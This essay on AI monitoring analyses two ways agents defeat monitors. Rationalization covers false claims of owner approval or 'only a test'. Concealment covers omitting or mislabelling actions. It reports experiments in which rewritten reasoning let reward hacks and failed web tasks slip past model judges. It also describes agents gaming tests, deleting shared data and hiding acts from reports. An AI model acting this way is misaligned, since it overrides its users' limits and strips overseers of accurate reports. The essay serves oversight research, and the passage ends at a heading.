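# Rationalization and concealment as two ways an AI model can defeat its monitor

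## What a monitor reads and the two ways it can be led astray

AI monitoring means watching an AI system at work to catch its mistakes and forbidden actions, if possible before they do harm. It matters most for agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a shell, a browser or a code editor and can work through long tasks with little human attention. A monitor is a model or a person that reads a record of what an agent does and decides whether to allow it, flag it or block it. People cannot read everything agents produce, so the monitor is now often another AI model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors, many of them built from the developers' own models, as the main oversight of the agents that AI companies run internally.

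How well monitoring works depends on both the monitor and the agent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. According to the paper, a better monitor gets more out of the same record, and some agents leave records that are harder to read than others. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

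An agent can get a forbidden action past its monitor in two ways. It can act openly and argue that the action is acceptable, which is rationalization, or it can hide the action or its purpose, which is concealment. A monitor that is easily persuaded may do better if it reads less of what the agent writes, while one that misses hidden things may need to read more. Choosing what a monitor sees therefore implies a judgment, intended or not, about which weakness is worse.

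### What goes into the record

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up space on a company's reporting database. The agent finds a large table that two other teams also use and deletes it.

A full record of that session would contain five kinds of material:

- the user's messages, here the engineer's request;
- the agent's actions, including the command that deleted the table;
- the tool outputs, such as the database's confirmation that the table is gone;
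- the agent's explanations, meaning its progress notes and its final report to the engineer;
- the chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts.

Few monitors see an agent's full record. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model monitors that review an agent's actions (including tool outputs), its chain of thought, or both. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the monitor in its coding tool a narrower view. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out the agent's prose and the tool outputs. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor therefore cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

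Human reviewers often receive an agent's code along with the agent's own account of what it did and why. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who argue that reviewers tend to go along with the agent's stated intent, and that even a sharp reviewer loses some independence this way.

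Two names for these arrangements come from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). An action monitor reads what the agent does but neither its chain of thought nor its explanations. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the chain of thought as well as the actions. (In some experiments researchers show a monitor the chain of thought alone, which changes the picture considerably, as an example below makes plain.)

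### From a suspicion score to a decision

A model acting as a monitor commonly returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that something is wrong. The system flags any run that scores above a chosen threshold. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) shows one way to set that threshold. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had its monitors score innocent runs, in which the agent did only its assigned task, and set the threshold so that 5% of those runs would be flagged. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the threshold was 0.12. That monitor scored one run at 0.03 even though the agent had carried out a secret side task, so the system did not flag it.

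A monitor has two error rates. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad actions that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad, and the monitor flags 15 of the bad ones and 49 of the other 980. Its miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and its false-alarm rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Even at that low false-alarm rate, 49 of the 64 flags are false, and somebody has to review each one.

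For a given monitor, lowering the threshold for flagging reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. A miss rate therefore means little without the matching false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything misses nothing. Some developers soften the trade-off by running monitors in series. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system OpenAI set out in October 2026, in which the first layer accepts some false alarms to catch as much as possible, and later layers use more computing power to examine whatever looks suspicious.

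Rationalization and concealment both lower the monitor's score. An excuse gives the monitor grounds to score a visible action lower, and probability theory can determine how much lower the score should be. Concealment removes evidence that would have raised the score. Because both produce the same low score, a miss rate alone doesn't show which one caused the misses.

### Two versions of one deletion

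In the first version of the database example, the agent writes in its final report that it removed the large table and falsely claims that the table's owner had approved. In the second version, the agent lists the old log files it compressed and the space it recovered, but doesn't mention the table.

The first version is rationalization, in which the agent leaves a suspicious action visible but gives reasons why it is acceptable, whether or not it believes them. The second is concealment, in which the agent keeps the action, its effect or its purpose out of what the monitor reads. Whether something counts as concealed therefore depends on the record and who is reading it. The second report hides the deletion from an engineer who reads only the report, but not from a monitor that reads the commands.

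Rationalizations commonly take one of three forms. The agent may justify the action by the task, writing that the engineer asked for space and that no other table was large enough to provide it. This excuse is often the hardest to dismiss because it is partly true: the user did want the goal, but never authorized this way of reaching it. Anthropic centers its monitor's instructions on that distinction. The monitor has to decide whether the user authorized the action, and it is not enough that the action relates to the user's goal.

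In the database example, the agent relies on claimed authorization, a statement that someone with the authority to permit the action did so. Such a claim may be based on a real message. Anthropic gives the typical excuse that the user "implicitly approved" something earlier, which stretches that message to cover more than the user meant.

The remaining form is the claim that this is only a test. The agent would write that the database looks like a practice copy, so no real data can be lost. Agents have some reason to think this, since developers do test them in artificial settings. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes that OpenAI examined from real coding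 work. The second range is more troubling for a monitor, because a model that voices the suspicion during real work has a false excuse, and a monitor that cannot check the surroundings for itself may find it plausible.

The table sets the two versions of the deletion against three kinds of monitor.

| The monitor reads | The agent claims that the owner approved | The agent's report leaves the deletion out |
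|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The delete command, without the claim | The delete command, provided that the log shows what really ran |
| Actions and explanations | The delete command and the claim of approval | The delete command and a report that does not mention it, so that a comparison would expose the gap |
| Actions and chain of thought | The delete command and the agent's reasoning, which may repeat the claim or may admit that nobody asked the owner | The delete command and the agent's reasoning, which may mention the omission or may pass over it |

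The whole right-hand column depends on the proviso about the log, which can fail in practice. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained tool calls that did not show the command the agent had actually run.

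The monitor in the bottom row has the most to read, but it may not be the best placed to catch misbehavior. The chain of thought can reveal misbehavior or rationalize it, and the monitor has no advance information about which it is getting. Only experiments can show whether the extra text informs such a monitor more than it sways it.

### Sorting the mixed cases

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. A failure counts as rationalization if a careful reader of the same record could have found the fault, and as concealment otherwise.

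The careful reader is a person with enough time and knowledge of the task who sees exactly what the monitor saw. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) draws a similar distinction between an ideal monitor, which has perfect knowledge of the system it watches, and a practical one built from imperfect approximations. Information that the ideal monitor cannot recover is missing from the text, and anything else the practical monitor misses is a failure of reading. The careful reader is a lower standard than the ideal monitor, which could in principle extract meaning from text that no person would understand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also uses a human reader as its standard, and therefore presents its results as a lower bound. Likewise, a sufficiently strong machine might be able to read some of what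 this test counts as concealment.

An agent can give a harmful change a harmless-sounding label, for example by logging the deletion of a table as routine cleanup of temporary tables. Anyone skimming the log could miss the deletion, and anyone who notices it may accept it because the table is described as temporary. A monitor that can see the command can check which table was deleted and ask who else was using it, so if it accepts the label anyway, it has fallen for a rationalization. If the monitor receives only a list of labels, it can't detect the problem however carefully it reads, and the failure is one of concealment.

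An example that OpenAI published has the same structure. An agent that was supposed to make a program pass its tests removed the check inside one test, and added a comment presenting the edit as an adjustment to what the program was expected to do. Anyone reading the edit could see that the test no longer tested anything. In that experiment, however, the monitor read only the chain of thought, where the agent had considered several approaches without making clear that it would disable the test. For that monitor the cheating was concealed. Had it read the edit too, the only thing standing between it and the truth would have been a bland comment. (Mislabelled changes have since turned up in a real incident as well.)

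A chain of thought can also omit the real motive while offering another. Exame rightly notes that leaving out an influence and inventing a justification are different acts, but a model can do both in one paragraph. Suppose the agent deleted the table because its instructions reward it for the amount of space it frees, but its reasoning mentions only that the table looked out of date. Whether this is rationalization or concealment depends on which fault the monitor was supposed to find. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates why a model behaved as it did from which steps it took and what properties its output has. If the monitor's job is to catch unauthorized deletions, the fault is visible in the record and the agent has only rationalized it. But if the monitor is supposed to find out what drives the agent, the agent has concealed the fault, because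 the reward appears nowhere in the record. So the test gives a definite answer only once someone has specified both the record and the fault.

An agent may also believe its own excuse. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the reasons agents do damage, and gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one that belongs only to a test. Our agent might likewise have seen an unfamiliar table name and sincerely concluded that the table was a leftover. Other agents reach a sincere-looking conclusion less innocently, through motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, borrow this term from psychology for reasoning that starts from a desired outcome, plays up the points in its favour and plays down the rest. In a trained model, the desired outcome is the one that training rewarded. They point out that a chain of thought could faithfully record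 such reasoning and still mislead a monitor. A faithful chain of thought matches how the model reached its decision, but the decision may still be unsound.

The test doesn't depend on whether the agent believes what it writes, because a monitor reading a transcript can seldom establish that, and the table is gone either way. Belief matters later, when a developer has to decide whether the agent needs clearer instructions or different training, but the monitor has to make its decision well before then.

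Sometimes an agent rationalizes an action and then conceals it in the same episode. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that read vague wording as permission and then left the act out of its report. In this case, the test gives a different result for a monitor that could see the wording and the action than for the person who received only the report.

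A monitor can also miss an action that the agent neither rationalized nor hid. For example, a weak monitor may read a bare delete command and fail to notice that it matters, even though a careful reader would have caught it. Experiments on rationalization therefore need a comparison in which the monitor sees the same action without the agent's reasons. Otherwise, misses caused by inattention would be counted as persuasion.

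## What probability theory predicts about reasons and missing evidence

A monitor that has read a suspicious action and then reads an excuse for it must decide how far the excuse should change its estimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the correct amount. It is easiest to use with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. For a monitor that sees an action and a reason, the rule takes this form:

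posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the action × likelihood ratio of the reason, given the action

The prior odds are the odds of misbehaviour before the monitor sees any evidence. The likelihood ratio of the action is how many times more likely a misbehaving agent is to take that action than an innocent one. The last term is the same ratio for the stated reason, but only among agents that have already taken the action. This restriction matters because agents seldom explain routine actions. If the monitor compared agents that give reasons with agents in general, it would find every reason suspicious, when the reason may only show that the action was unusual, which the monitor has already counted.

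### The same score from two different faults

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action in 100 is bad and that a misbehaving agent is 50 times as likely as an innocent one to delete a large shared table. The monitor flags any action with more than a 20% probability of being bad, a sensible threshold for a developer who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The prior odds are 1 to 99. The deletion raises them to 50 to 99, a probability of 33.6%, so the monitor flags it.

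Now the agent adds that the table's owner approved. The sentence takes no effort to write, so suppose that every agent that deletes such a table writes it, guilty or innocent. The correct likelihood ratio is then 1, and the score should stay at 33.6%. A monitor that wrongly treats the sentence as ten times likelier from an innocent agent divides the odds by ten, to 5 to 99, or 4.8%, and the deletion goes through. Any factor above roughly two would also take this score below the threshold.

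In the other version, the agent hides the deletion, and the monitor sees only that the database has gained more free space than the compressed log files can explain. Such gaps often have innocent causes, so this one is only 5 times more likely with a misbehaving agent than with a well-behaved one. The odds are again 5 to 99, and the score is again 4.8%. Unlike in the first case, the monitor read its evidence correctly but had too little of it.

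The two cases differ once the monitor checks the excuse. Suppose it can search the company's messages for the owner's approval. True claims fail this check 10% of the time, perhaps because the owner agreed in an unrecorded conversation, and false claims fail it 95% of the time. A failed check is 9.5 times as likely when the claim is false, and it raises the score for the visible deletion to 82.8% if the monitor also withdraws the credit it gave the excuse. If the monitor keeps that credit, the score reaches only 32.4%, which is still enough for a flag. The hidden deletion comes with no claim to check, so the monitor can investigate further but has nothing specific to look for.

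An example with counts shows how much this difference matters. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 actions are bad. Deletions of this kind make up 500 of the bad actions and 990 of the 99,000 innocent ones, so their rate is still 50 times as high among bad actions. In the hidden version, the trace appears in 500 bad runs and 9,900 innocent ones. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4.

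| What the monitor does | Bad deletions flagged, of 500 | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the deletion and ignores the excuse | 500 | 990 | 990 |
| Sees the deletion and gives the excuse tenfold credit | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Sees the deletion and flags it if the excuse fails the check | 475 | 99 | 199 |
| Sees only the trace and lets it pass | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Sees only the trace and flags it every time | 500 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

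The credulous monitor could halve its losses by ignoring the excuse, or cut them by 90% by checking it. The monitor with only the trace needs more evidence to reduce its losses, because better judgment wouldn't help. Its best option is to let the deletion pass, for a loss of 2,000, since it can't catch the 500 without also raising 9,900 false alarms.

### Reasons that cost nothing

Economists have studied cheap talk for decades. The term covers any message, including an excuse, that does not itself change what anyone gains or loses. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who does not, but who must make a decision that affects both. In equilibrium, when each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's, the sender reports only the range in which the truth lies. The report can be more informative when the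 two sides want more similar things.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the company learns nothing from the claim. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, the company can still learn something by sorting her answers into a few broad grades, because claiming the next grade up may be a bigger exaggeration than she wants.

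A monitor that can only allow or flag is in the same position as the company with the better-paid job, because guilty and innocent agents both want approval. In *Lecture 4*, from his MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) gives the general result that if the sender always wants the same one of two decisions, no equilibrium carries any information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and shows that such a signal leaves every prior belief unchanged. In the odds formula, a neutral reason multiplies the odds by 1.

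The result is limited, because a sender who always wants a sale can still say something useful if the buyer has more than two options. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods truthfully says which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. By the same logic, an agent might credibly tell a monitor which of two risky steps deserves a closer look, even though its assurance that both are fine gives the monitor no information.

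Farrell and Rabin also remark that real people lie less, and question one another's statements less, than the theory suggests they should. Suppose one guilty agent in five admits that nobody approved the deletion, while every innocent agent claims approval. An innocent agent is then 1.25 times as likely as a guilty one to claim approval, so the claim should lower the score from 33.6% to 28.8%. An ideal monitor would make that adjustment and still flag the deletion.

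### When silence counts as evidence

The analysis changes if the receiver can verify what the sender claims. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples who may keep quiet about the number inside but cannot lie about it. Buyers know that he has counted the apples. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples in it he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, he does best to tell them the exact number.

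Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the argument as unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it. Silence then suggests less than the best news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on. The post is about an exception, in which firms stay quiet because they are unsure what their audience wants to hear.

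The argument works only if checking is easy and false statements are always discovered. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which fails this condition because no patient can verify it. Grossman also treats a checkable statement that the seller will not guarantee as equivalent to saying nothing. The receiver must also know that the sender has the information. Milgrom's buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom mentions, but does not explore, the case in which the buyer cannot tell how much data the salesman holds.

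Claimed authorization can meet these conditions. If the company keeps its messages on file, an agent with real approval can point to the message that gave it. Suppose nine in ten innocent agents do so and no guilty agent can. If an agent merely asserts approval, the odds that it is guilty then rise tenfold, and the score for the deletion rises from 33.6% to 83.5%. The bare assertion was uninformative when no agent could support it, but it is now strong evidence of guilt because an agent with real approval would probably have pointed to the message.

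A hidden deletion falls into the case that Milgrom left aside, because the monitor doesn't know there was a deletion to report and so doesn't notice that the report leaves it out. Every report omits most of what happened, so a monitor that treated each omission as an admission of wrongdoing would flag every report. Concealment is therefore hardest to detect when the monitor has no independent list of what the agent did. If the monitor has even an incomplete list, an action that is on the list but missing from the report becomes suspicious.

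In another variant in Milgrom's paper, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's data points. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he was shown. An engineer could read an agent's short progress report the same way. This would at least keep the engineer from treating a list of small successes as evidence about the steps it leaves out, though the engineer would still have to know that there were other steps.

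*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk and verifiable disclosure at opposite ends of a continuum. Where an agent's excuse falls on that continuum depends largely on what the monitor can look up. Anthropic's monitor, for instance, can check a claim that the user gave permission, but without tool outputs it can't check a claim about what a database query returned. Developers can therefore make some excuses riskier for a guilty agent by giving the monitor the relevant records, without retraining either one.

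All these models assume two parties who anticipate each other's moves, which language models may not do. An agent may write excuses because its training data is full of them. The odds formula doesn't depend on that assumption. It requires only how often guilty and innocent agents write a given sentence, whatever their reasons.

### Why extra text cannot hurt an ideal reader

An ideal reader knows those frequencies and applies the formula without error. Given the agent's explanation as well as the action, it can ignore the explanation and decide as it would have without it, so on average the explanation never makes it do worse. It does better if the explanation sometimes gives it good reason to change its decision. Wolitzky's notes give the game-theoretic counterpart, that the receiver prefers any equilibrium in which messages carry information to one in which it ignores them. In the worked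 example, the excuse and a way of checking it together reduced the cost from 990 to 199.

That claim holds only on average. Of the 500 false claims of approval, 25 pass the check, and an ideal monitor lets those deletions through, although it would have flagged them on the action alone. Those losses are worth accepting because the check also clears 891 innocent deletions.

The argument also assumes that reading takes no time or effort and that the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone reads what it writes. Neither assumption always holds. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that showing users a model's reasoning could pressure developers to train that reasoning to look safe, which would make it less useful as evidence.

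With the agent's behaviour held fixed, though, extra text can only do harm if the monitor misreads it. Some real monitors catch fewer bad actions at the same false-alarm rate once they have seen the agent's reasons, which means they give those reasons the wrong weight. A developer can work around this defect by removing the reasons, but then loses the improvement a better monitor would have gained from them. Concealment can defeat even a monitor without this defect, since one that scores the hidden deletion at 4.8% has weighed its evidence perfectly and still misses the deletion.

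### Reasoning that a model needs and reasoning that it presents

So far the agent has been free to write whatever it likes, but some of its chain of thought consists of steps it has to write down to do the task. Emmons and colleagues drew this distinction in 2025. Dhoot, whose 2026 post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeats and extends their experiments, calls the necessary kind "chain of thought as computation" and the other kind "chain of thought as rationalization". Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a necessity to think out loud and a propensity to do so.

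The necessity comes from the Transformer architecture, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer produces each small piece of text by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only through text that the model writes and then reads. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the written text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there.

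Dhoot tested the idea on 11 models by planting a wrong answer alongside multiple-choice questions the models could usually answer correctly. When the planted answer was in plain view, every model adopted it without saying so more often than chance would explain, by 3 to 38 percentage points. When the model had to calculate the planted answer, that excess generally fell close to zero, and models that did adopt the answer wrote out the calculation. This fits the theory, but Dhoot points out that the models may have adopted these answers less often because they could not work them out or were less inclined to follow them.

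Models also differ in how much they need written reasoning. Dhoot measured this need as accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy when the model had to answer at once. Most of the models needed to write out multi-digit multiplication, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A developer who shows that one model must write out its reasoning for a task therefore cannot assume the same of the next model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* adds that changes in training or architecture could remove the need, for instance if models came to reason in internal states instead of words.

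Concealment is harder when a forbidden plan takes many dependent steps, because the agent must write some of the plan where a chain-of-thought monitor can read it. But the agent only has to write down the reasoning it needs to carry out the plan. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task the written part might look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden, and that some dangerous actions take little reasoning. Deleting a table, for example, doesn't require the agent to write down what it is doing, let alone why.

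The constraint does not apply to rationalization. An agent doesn't need the sentence "the owner approved" to run a delete command, so it can freely include or omit the sentence, however hard the rest of the task was. A monitor reading a long chain of thought should check, for each passage, whether the agent could have finished the task without it. If so, the passage's weight as evidence depends only on how often guilty and innocent agents have written such passages. Motivated reasoning complicates this test, because an agent that argues itself into an action may have needed the argument to act, even if the argument is unsound.

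Text that a model didn't need to write can still be valuable evidence when it counts against the model. Korbak and colleagues note that misbehaving models often state their intentions outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Innocent agents rarely have reason to write this, so it has a high likelihood ratio. Dhoot found that models usually mentioned using a planted answer even when they could have used it silently. The omission rate was at most 30% for every combination of model and task. He suspects this openness is a habit from training that could disappear if developers optimized models against monitors.

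### The quantities that theory leaves open

The odds formula takes its ratios as inputs, so it cannot be used to work out how much weight a real monitor gives an excuse, how strong a trace real concealment leaves, or how often agents attempt rationalization or concealment. It also does not determine which way a monitor will err. A monitor could be too trusting, as in the worked example, or it could treat every explanation as a sign of guilt and send its reviewers too many false alarms.

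An experimenter can measure how much credit a monitor gives a reason by converting its scores with and without the reason to odds and dividing one by the other. A drop from 33.6% to 4.8% means that the reason lowered the monitor's odds of guilt by a factor of ten. Whether that was too much depends on how often guilty and innocent agents write the same thing, so the experimenter must know which agents were guilty or supply a reason known to be worthless. Concealment is harder to measure, because somebody has to find out what the agent did from a source other than the record the monitor reads.

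## Experiments that keep the action fixed and change the stated reasons

The most direct way to measure how much credit a monitor gives to stated reasons is to show it the same run twice, with identical commands and outputs but different accompanying text. If the verdict changes by more than the small random variation that models show when they score the same thing twice, the text caused the change.

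A lower score after the change doesn't always mean that the monitor was too trusting. The deletion of the shared table warranted a score of 33.6% on its own. Suppose the agent's original reasoning admits that nobody approved the deletion, and guilty agents write such admissions 20 times as often as innocent ones. The score then rises to 91%. If an experimenter replaces the admission with an empty claim of approval, an ideal monitor's score drops back to 33.6%, because the admission is gone and the claim gives no evidence either way. Only a score below 33.6% would show misplaced trust. A version with no reasoning shows that baseline, in addition to ruling out inattention.

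### Failed web tasks that judges came to accept

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) applied this design to agents that carry out tasks on websites, such as booking a hotel or finding a product. The researchers gathered 800 runs covering 659 tasks and used nine models as judges. Each judge received the task, the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages and the agent's written reasoning, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Another model then rewrote the reasoning and left everything else unchanged. A judge that accepts a failed run makes the same kind of error as a monitor that misses misconduct.

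In a pilot on 50 tasks, two agents built on the same model had different instructions about how to write their reasoning. They succeeded about equally often, yet two judges overestimated one agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. Because such instructions can also change what an agent does, the main experiment kept the actions fixed and altered the reasoning text only after the run was over.

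The size of the effect depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4o accepted 29% of failed runs with their original reasoning and about 56% after the most damaging kind of rewrite, which reversed 42% of its correct rejections. The same kind of rewrite raised false approvals by about 7.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The paper's headline figure, a rise of "up to 90%", can mislead because it is relative to each judge's starting rate. In one comparison, o4-mini's false approvals more than doubled, but only from about 6% to 14%, so it was still far more reliable than GPT-4o.

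Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of which judges would resist being swayed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost identical F1 scores on the original runs, 0.850 and 0.855, but one was much easier to sway than the other. (F1 combines the share of successes that a judge recognizes with the share of its approvals that are correct.)

In one run, the user wanted a hotel package starting on 30 March and the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the mistake at first, but accepted the run after the agent's stated reasoning was changed, although the list of actions still included the wrong date. A careful reader would have caught this, so the failure is one of rationalization. Difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of the problem. With text captions in place of screenshots, GPT-4o's false approvals still rose by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots.

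The researchers tried several remedies that need no retraining. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly cut the rise from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B, a small open model. A checklist of the task's requirements helped some judges more than others. Taking a majority vote over up to 32 judgments, or letting a judge reason for longer, brought moderate gains that tended to level off with more computation.

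Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning, reduced the share of reversed verdicts by up to 30–40% in relative terms, but they also increased false alarms, with judges recognizing 10 to 20 percentage points fewer of the genuine successes. o4-mini lost about 13 points when the agents' reasoning was removed, even when that reasoning was unaltered. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that the remedies mostly made the judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from false claims. A developer could get much the same trade-off by moving the judge's decision threshold.

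### Hacks that show in the commands and hacks that do not

The screenshots in those web tasks could often show whether the agent had succeeded, but monitors of coding agents sometimes have less evidence. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, studied reward hacks, in which an agent passes a task's automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. They took 1,095 hacks and 984 honest solutions from a public collection of command-line tasks. Their main monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest solutions. It flagged 8.4% of them because many runs had the same score.

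They then classified a hack as reasoning-dependent if one monitor caught it from the full record but another, which read only the actions and outputs, missed it. This group contained 251 hacks, or 23% of the total. In a typical case, the agent deletes the difficult part of a program and leaves something simple that happens to pass. The commands look like an ordinary simplification, and only the agent's reasoning shows that it was avoiding the work. The commands were usually enough to identify the other 77%.

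A separate model rewrote the agents' reasoning to read as honest work and left every command and output unchanged. The table shows the results for 150 hacks drawn at random from those the first monitor had caught. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of hack | Number | Caught with the original reasoning | Caught after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the actions | 117 | 117 | about 108 |
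| Reasoning-dependent | 33 | 30 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 147 | about 110 |

The pooled catch rate fell from 98% to 73% because the monitor missed nearly all the hacks in the smaller, reasoning-dependent group, though it still caught nearly all those in the larger one. The pooled figure therefore depends mainly on the mix of hacks in the collection. If half of them had been reasoning-dependent, the same monitor would have caught about 48%. A developer who reads the agent's reasoning to catch what the actions don't show needs the figure for the reasoning-dependent group. On a larger sample of 209 such hacks, the catch rate fell from 96% to 4%.

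Shiromani and Richter offer three replies to the objection that the definition guarantees this collapse by selecting hacks whose actions look innocent. First, a paraphrase that kept the meaning lowered the catch rate only from 91% to 85%, so editing alone has little effect. Second, when they changed the monitor and the threshold that defined the group, its share of all hacks ranged from 10% to 44%, but the catch rate still dropped by 82 to 94 points. Third, they sorted the hacks by the collection's own labels, which involve no monitor. The catch rate fell from 99% to 64% for hacks that left work undone and from 97% to 87% for hacks that tampered with the checking.

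These replies show that the loss is real, but they don't show that the monitor was gullible. On the reasoning-dependent hacks, the monitor's average score was 0.09 after the rewrite and 0.11 when it read the actions alone. If these averages are treated as probabilities, the innocent explanation lowered the odds of guilt by a factor of only about 1.25 compared with no reasoning. Almost all the earlier suspicion had come from the agent's own admissions, and an ideal monitor would have lost that evidence too. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, also missed 81% of these hacks when it read only the actions. Most of the drop in the monitor's score therefore looks like the result of concealing the agent's purpose, even though the researchers produced it by supplying reasons.

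The results of the attempted defences fit this reading. Telling the monitor to look for hollow solutions raised its catch rate on the rewritten hacks from 3% to only 10%, and telling it to compare the reasoning with the commands raised it to only 5%. The comparison revealed little because the false part of the reasoning was the agent's stated purpose, which no command output could contradict. Giving the monitor two worked examples of the problem raised the catch rate to 20%, and giving it a genuine solution to the same task raised it to 48%.

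Another defence was to tell the monitor to ignore the agent's narration and judge only the actions. The monitor gave an average score of 0.84 with the original reasoning and 0.14 with the rewritten reasoning, although a monitor that followed the instruction would have scored both versions equally. Telling a monitor to disregard text is therefore a poor substitute for removing the text in software, as Anthropic does with its coding monitor.

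*CoT Red-Handed* similarly found that reading the chain of thought helped monitors detect subtle sabotage but made them worse at detecting obvious sabotage. In *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring*, monitors' approval of policy violations rose by 9.5% on average when they could also read the chain of thought of the agent arguing for the violation.

### A fabricated story and a faithful one

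Shiromani and Richter also ran a small test of whether it matters that the agent's account is true. They took 25 hacks and gave the monitor different innocent accounts of the same actions. The monitor caught 21 of the hacks (84%) when the account contradicted the record, 20 (80%) when everything in the account about the actions was correct, and 20 when the account was vague.

The agent's actions explain why its story made so little difference. With the agent's own innocent narration, the monitor caught 20 of the 21 hacks whose commands touched the grading program. It missed the other four hacks, scoring each one 0.10. The researchers then took 20 of the runs and added a step that deleted the tests. The monitor flagged all 20, with an average score of 0.96 when the agent gave an innocent explanation and 0.99 when it admitted the deletion. This monitor seems to give the action more weight than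 the narration when the action is incriminating in itself. When the action could be innocent, the narration has more influence, and the monitor seldom looks for a reason to doubt it.

Twenty-five cases can't establish much more than that. The gap between 84% and 80% is a single hack, and the 95% confidence interval around 80% runs from about 61% to 91%. Even a gap of five hacks, all in the same direction, would not be statistically significant on the usual sign test, so a true difference of 20 points could easily have gone unnoticed. Missing all four hacks that had nothing incriminating in their commands is compatible with a true catch rate of nearly one in two. All 25 hacks also came from one model, GPT-5.4, working on one data-merging task, so they are much less varied than hacks from different tasks would be.

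A larger test from the same paper had the opposite result. On 50 reasoning-dependent hacks, the monitor caught 32% when the stories were meant to contradict the record, compared with roughly 4% for faithful rewrites on the larger samples. A contradiction added little when the commands already revealed the hack, but it gave the monitor a clue it otherwise lacked when they did not. The monitor still missed the other 68%, failing to use evidence it had. It is uncertain how serious this failure is, because two models asked to rate the stories' truthfulness gave quite different averages, 0.35 and 0.64 out of 1.

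### One advocate and a weak judge

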